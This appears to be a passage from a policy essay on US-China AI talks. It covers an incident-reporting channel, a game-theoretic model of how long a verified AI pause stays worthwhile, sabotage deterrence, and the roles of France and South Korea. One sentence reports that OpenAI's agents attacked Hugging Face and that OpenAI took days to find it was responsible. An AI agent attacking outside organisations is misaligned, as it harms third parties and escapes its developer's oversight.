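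The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After their presidents met in Washington in September, each government announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the term Trump prefers, and promises the next exchange by November. China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue" and says the exchange will take place in November. Neither passage limits what either country may develop.

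Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip rule followed six days later, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it.

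Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this. The new understanding is broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, which was about human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it is harder to hold anyone to.

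The presidents expected to meet once more in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even if the dialogue never covers the speed of AI development. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took days to work out that they were responsible. A similar attack on a Chinese hospital or bank could look like an American operation, and a quick, believable warning might prevent retaliation.

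### Why a lead buys time to answer cheating

An agreement to slow down would have to survive much more suspicion than an incident channel does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. Either might secretly resume capabilities work. The other can respond by restarting its own programme, but it has to detect the cheating before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. If the country that is behind cheats, the leader has until that country catches up to detect it.

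In Gan's simulations, a joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A one-year pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. But the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months, while the two could pause together for two years and lower the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until the follower also finishes, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

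The follower advances through its own research and through borrowing, which in Gan's main case closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to borrow, and the follower must cover the last stretch mostly by itself. Let *u* be the ratio of borrowed to own progress when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research runs at a steady speed, it catches up in

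lag × (1 + *u*) · ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

months. A follower six months behind that borrows almost nothing needs about six months. If it borrows half its progress, *u* is 1 and it needs 8.3 months. If it borrows four-fifths, *u* is 4 and it needs about 12. The main case has a six-month lag, a 12-month catch-up time and 81% of initial progress borrowed. The 12 months is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan's calibration derives the 81% from it, so neither is a measurement.

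The leader's time to respond shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both countries comply. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. In the main case, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the capability gap stays the same.

Whether the follower would cheat depends on the stakes, and Gan assigns them illustrative values. A pause that both countries keep is worth 2.5 to each, an open race is worth 1.0 to each, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the follower. If the leader catches the follower in time and restarts, the follower gets only 1.0, as in an open race. Cheating therefore risks 1.5 to gain 0.7, and it is no longer attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

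If inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*.

- At the start, *w* is 12 months, so *m* must be 0.032. That costs 0.86 and leaves each country 1.64, well above the 1.0 it would get from racing.
- After 18 months of compliance, *w* is 7.1 and monitoring costs 1.46. Each country keeps 1.04, barely enough.
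- After 24 months, *w* is 5.7 and monitoring costs 1.80. Each country keeps 0.70 and would rather race.

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. A follower that is also six months behind but keeps pace entirely through its own research can catch a stopped leader in six months, so *m* must be 0.064 from the first day. Monitoring would then cost 1.72 and leave each country with 0.78, so neither would sign. Halving the cost of monitoring would leave each with 1.64 at the start, but by Gan's formula the agreement would still last only about 11 months.

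The table gives his results for followers that all start six months behind.

| Share of follower's progress borrowed at the start | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Agreement pays until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 | Month 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | Never |
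| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Never |

This complicates the case for stopping distillation. In the main case, halving the rate of borrowing lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Both results assume that the follower does not make up the loss. If American defences against distillation hold but the Chinese lag stays at six months, Chinese developers have replaced borrowed progress with their own. The United States then has less time than before to respond to a secret advance, and this cannot be seen from the lag alone.

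A longer lead also has two opposite effects on an agreement. It gives the leader more time to respond, which supports Anthropic's view that the United States should negotiate from strength. But a country that expects to do badly in a race gains less from an agreement that freezes it in second place, and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader would win 60% rather than 50% of strategic control in an open race, Gan's agreement is worthwhile for only 2.9 months.

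Gan's conclusions depend as much on his assumptions as on his arithmetic. He treats the follower passing the frozen frontier as decisive, yet in his main case the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. If only the final milestone counted, the follower would gain little by cheating. The leader must also be willing to restart. When Gan replaces his mild stakes with the 80% risk from his own simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Even when monitoring is just strong enough to remove the incentive to cheat, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

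Negotiators can lengthen the agreement. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, it remains worthwhile until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. Faster growth in computing power shortens it. If computing power doubles every three months, the agreement is worthwhile for only 10.9 months, so limiting new chips during the pause should help. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these results and would need several such measures at once.

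### Sabotage as deterrence

A government that cannot verify a rival's restraint might threaten to sabotage the rival's AI programme. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a plan around this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the plan mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this plan, if any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none would try.

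*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of responses to a rival's AI project, from espionage to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and then to open attacks on power stations or data centres. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war, it recommends that states agree on what each step means, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing. It argues that great powers already deter each other in roughly this way.

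Under a plan like Karnofsky's, a long lead may not protect the leading developer, because a state that expects to lose has a reason to attack before the developer finishes. The developer's good intentions would help only if the rival government could see and believe them.

Rivals would have to judge how close a project is to superintelligence, which is harder than detecting a missile launch. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if its rival gained control of superintelligence. Sabotage would halve the chance of that, but carry a 10% risk of a war in which the government would lose 200 units. Sabotage is then worth attempting only if the government thinks its rival has more than a 40% chance of success. If the true chance is 25% but poor intelligence leads the government to estimate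 50%, it will attack when it should not.

Sabotage also only delays a rival's project. An attack on a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights elsewhere or the staff's knowledge, and better algorithms let a smaller, better-hidden site do the same work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whom Gan cites, note that technological progress can make deterrence temporary. Arbel and Tokson fear that a state facing defeat might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

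Defenders of the idea can reply that deterrence does not need certainty. In Gan's game, a 32% chance of discovery is enough, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. But the response in that game is to restart one's own programme, not to attack a nuclear power. Planners should therefore expect that frightened governments may consider sabotage, but should not rely on that threat to keep anyone safe. The leader can reduce the danger by securing its sites and letting evaluators confirm its limits to foreign governments as well as to competitors.

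### France, South Korea and other states

If Washington and Beijing paused, the frontier would stop moving and other countries could catch up. Gan's formula for a follower that borrows nothing gives a rough estimate of how long that would take. In his model, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power does research at a tenth of the leader's speed. A developer that started a year behind with that much computing power, growing at the same rate, would reach the frozen frontier in about 31 months. A five-year pause would therefore require either the participation of other countries or control over their chips.

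France could join such an agreement as a developer. Its best-known AI company, Mistral, has published the weights of many of its models, so if it caught up with the leading developers during a pause, one release could give everyone a model as capable as theirs. France depends on imported advanced chips, which gives the United States some influence over how fast it develops AI. But it also has nuclear weapons, and as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council it could veto a resolution making a halt binding. The worldwide loss of Fable for three weeks in the summer gave any country that relies on American models a reason to fund its own. A French government might reasonably refuse a pause that left it permanently dependent on two foreign suppliers.

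France can also bring together states that Washington and Beijing cannot. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing declaration on inclusive AI, while the United States and Britain declined to. The summit shows that countries don't always line up as democracies against authoritarian states, the division Amodei's argument depends on.

South Korea matters more for its chips than for its AI models. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which the best AI processors need to move data fast enough. Anthropic lists China's inability to make this memory at scale as one cause of China's chip shortage. American export controls therefore depend partly on what Korean companies sell, and Beijing can put pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix because both have large factories in China. South Korea also has its own models, and in 2025 its government chose five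 teams to build national ones.

Korean companies could also help to verify a pause. Every advanced AI processor contains a known amount of this memory, so inspectors could use sales records to check how many chips each country could have, without Washington or Beijing having to trust the other's count. South Korea would have more reason to open those records if it had a say in the agreement than if it only learned afterwards which customers it had lost.
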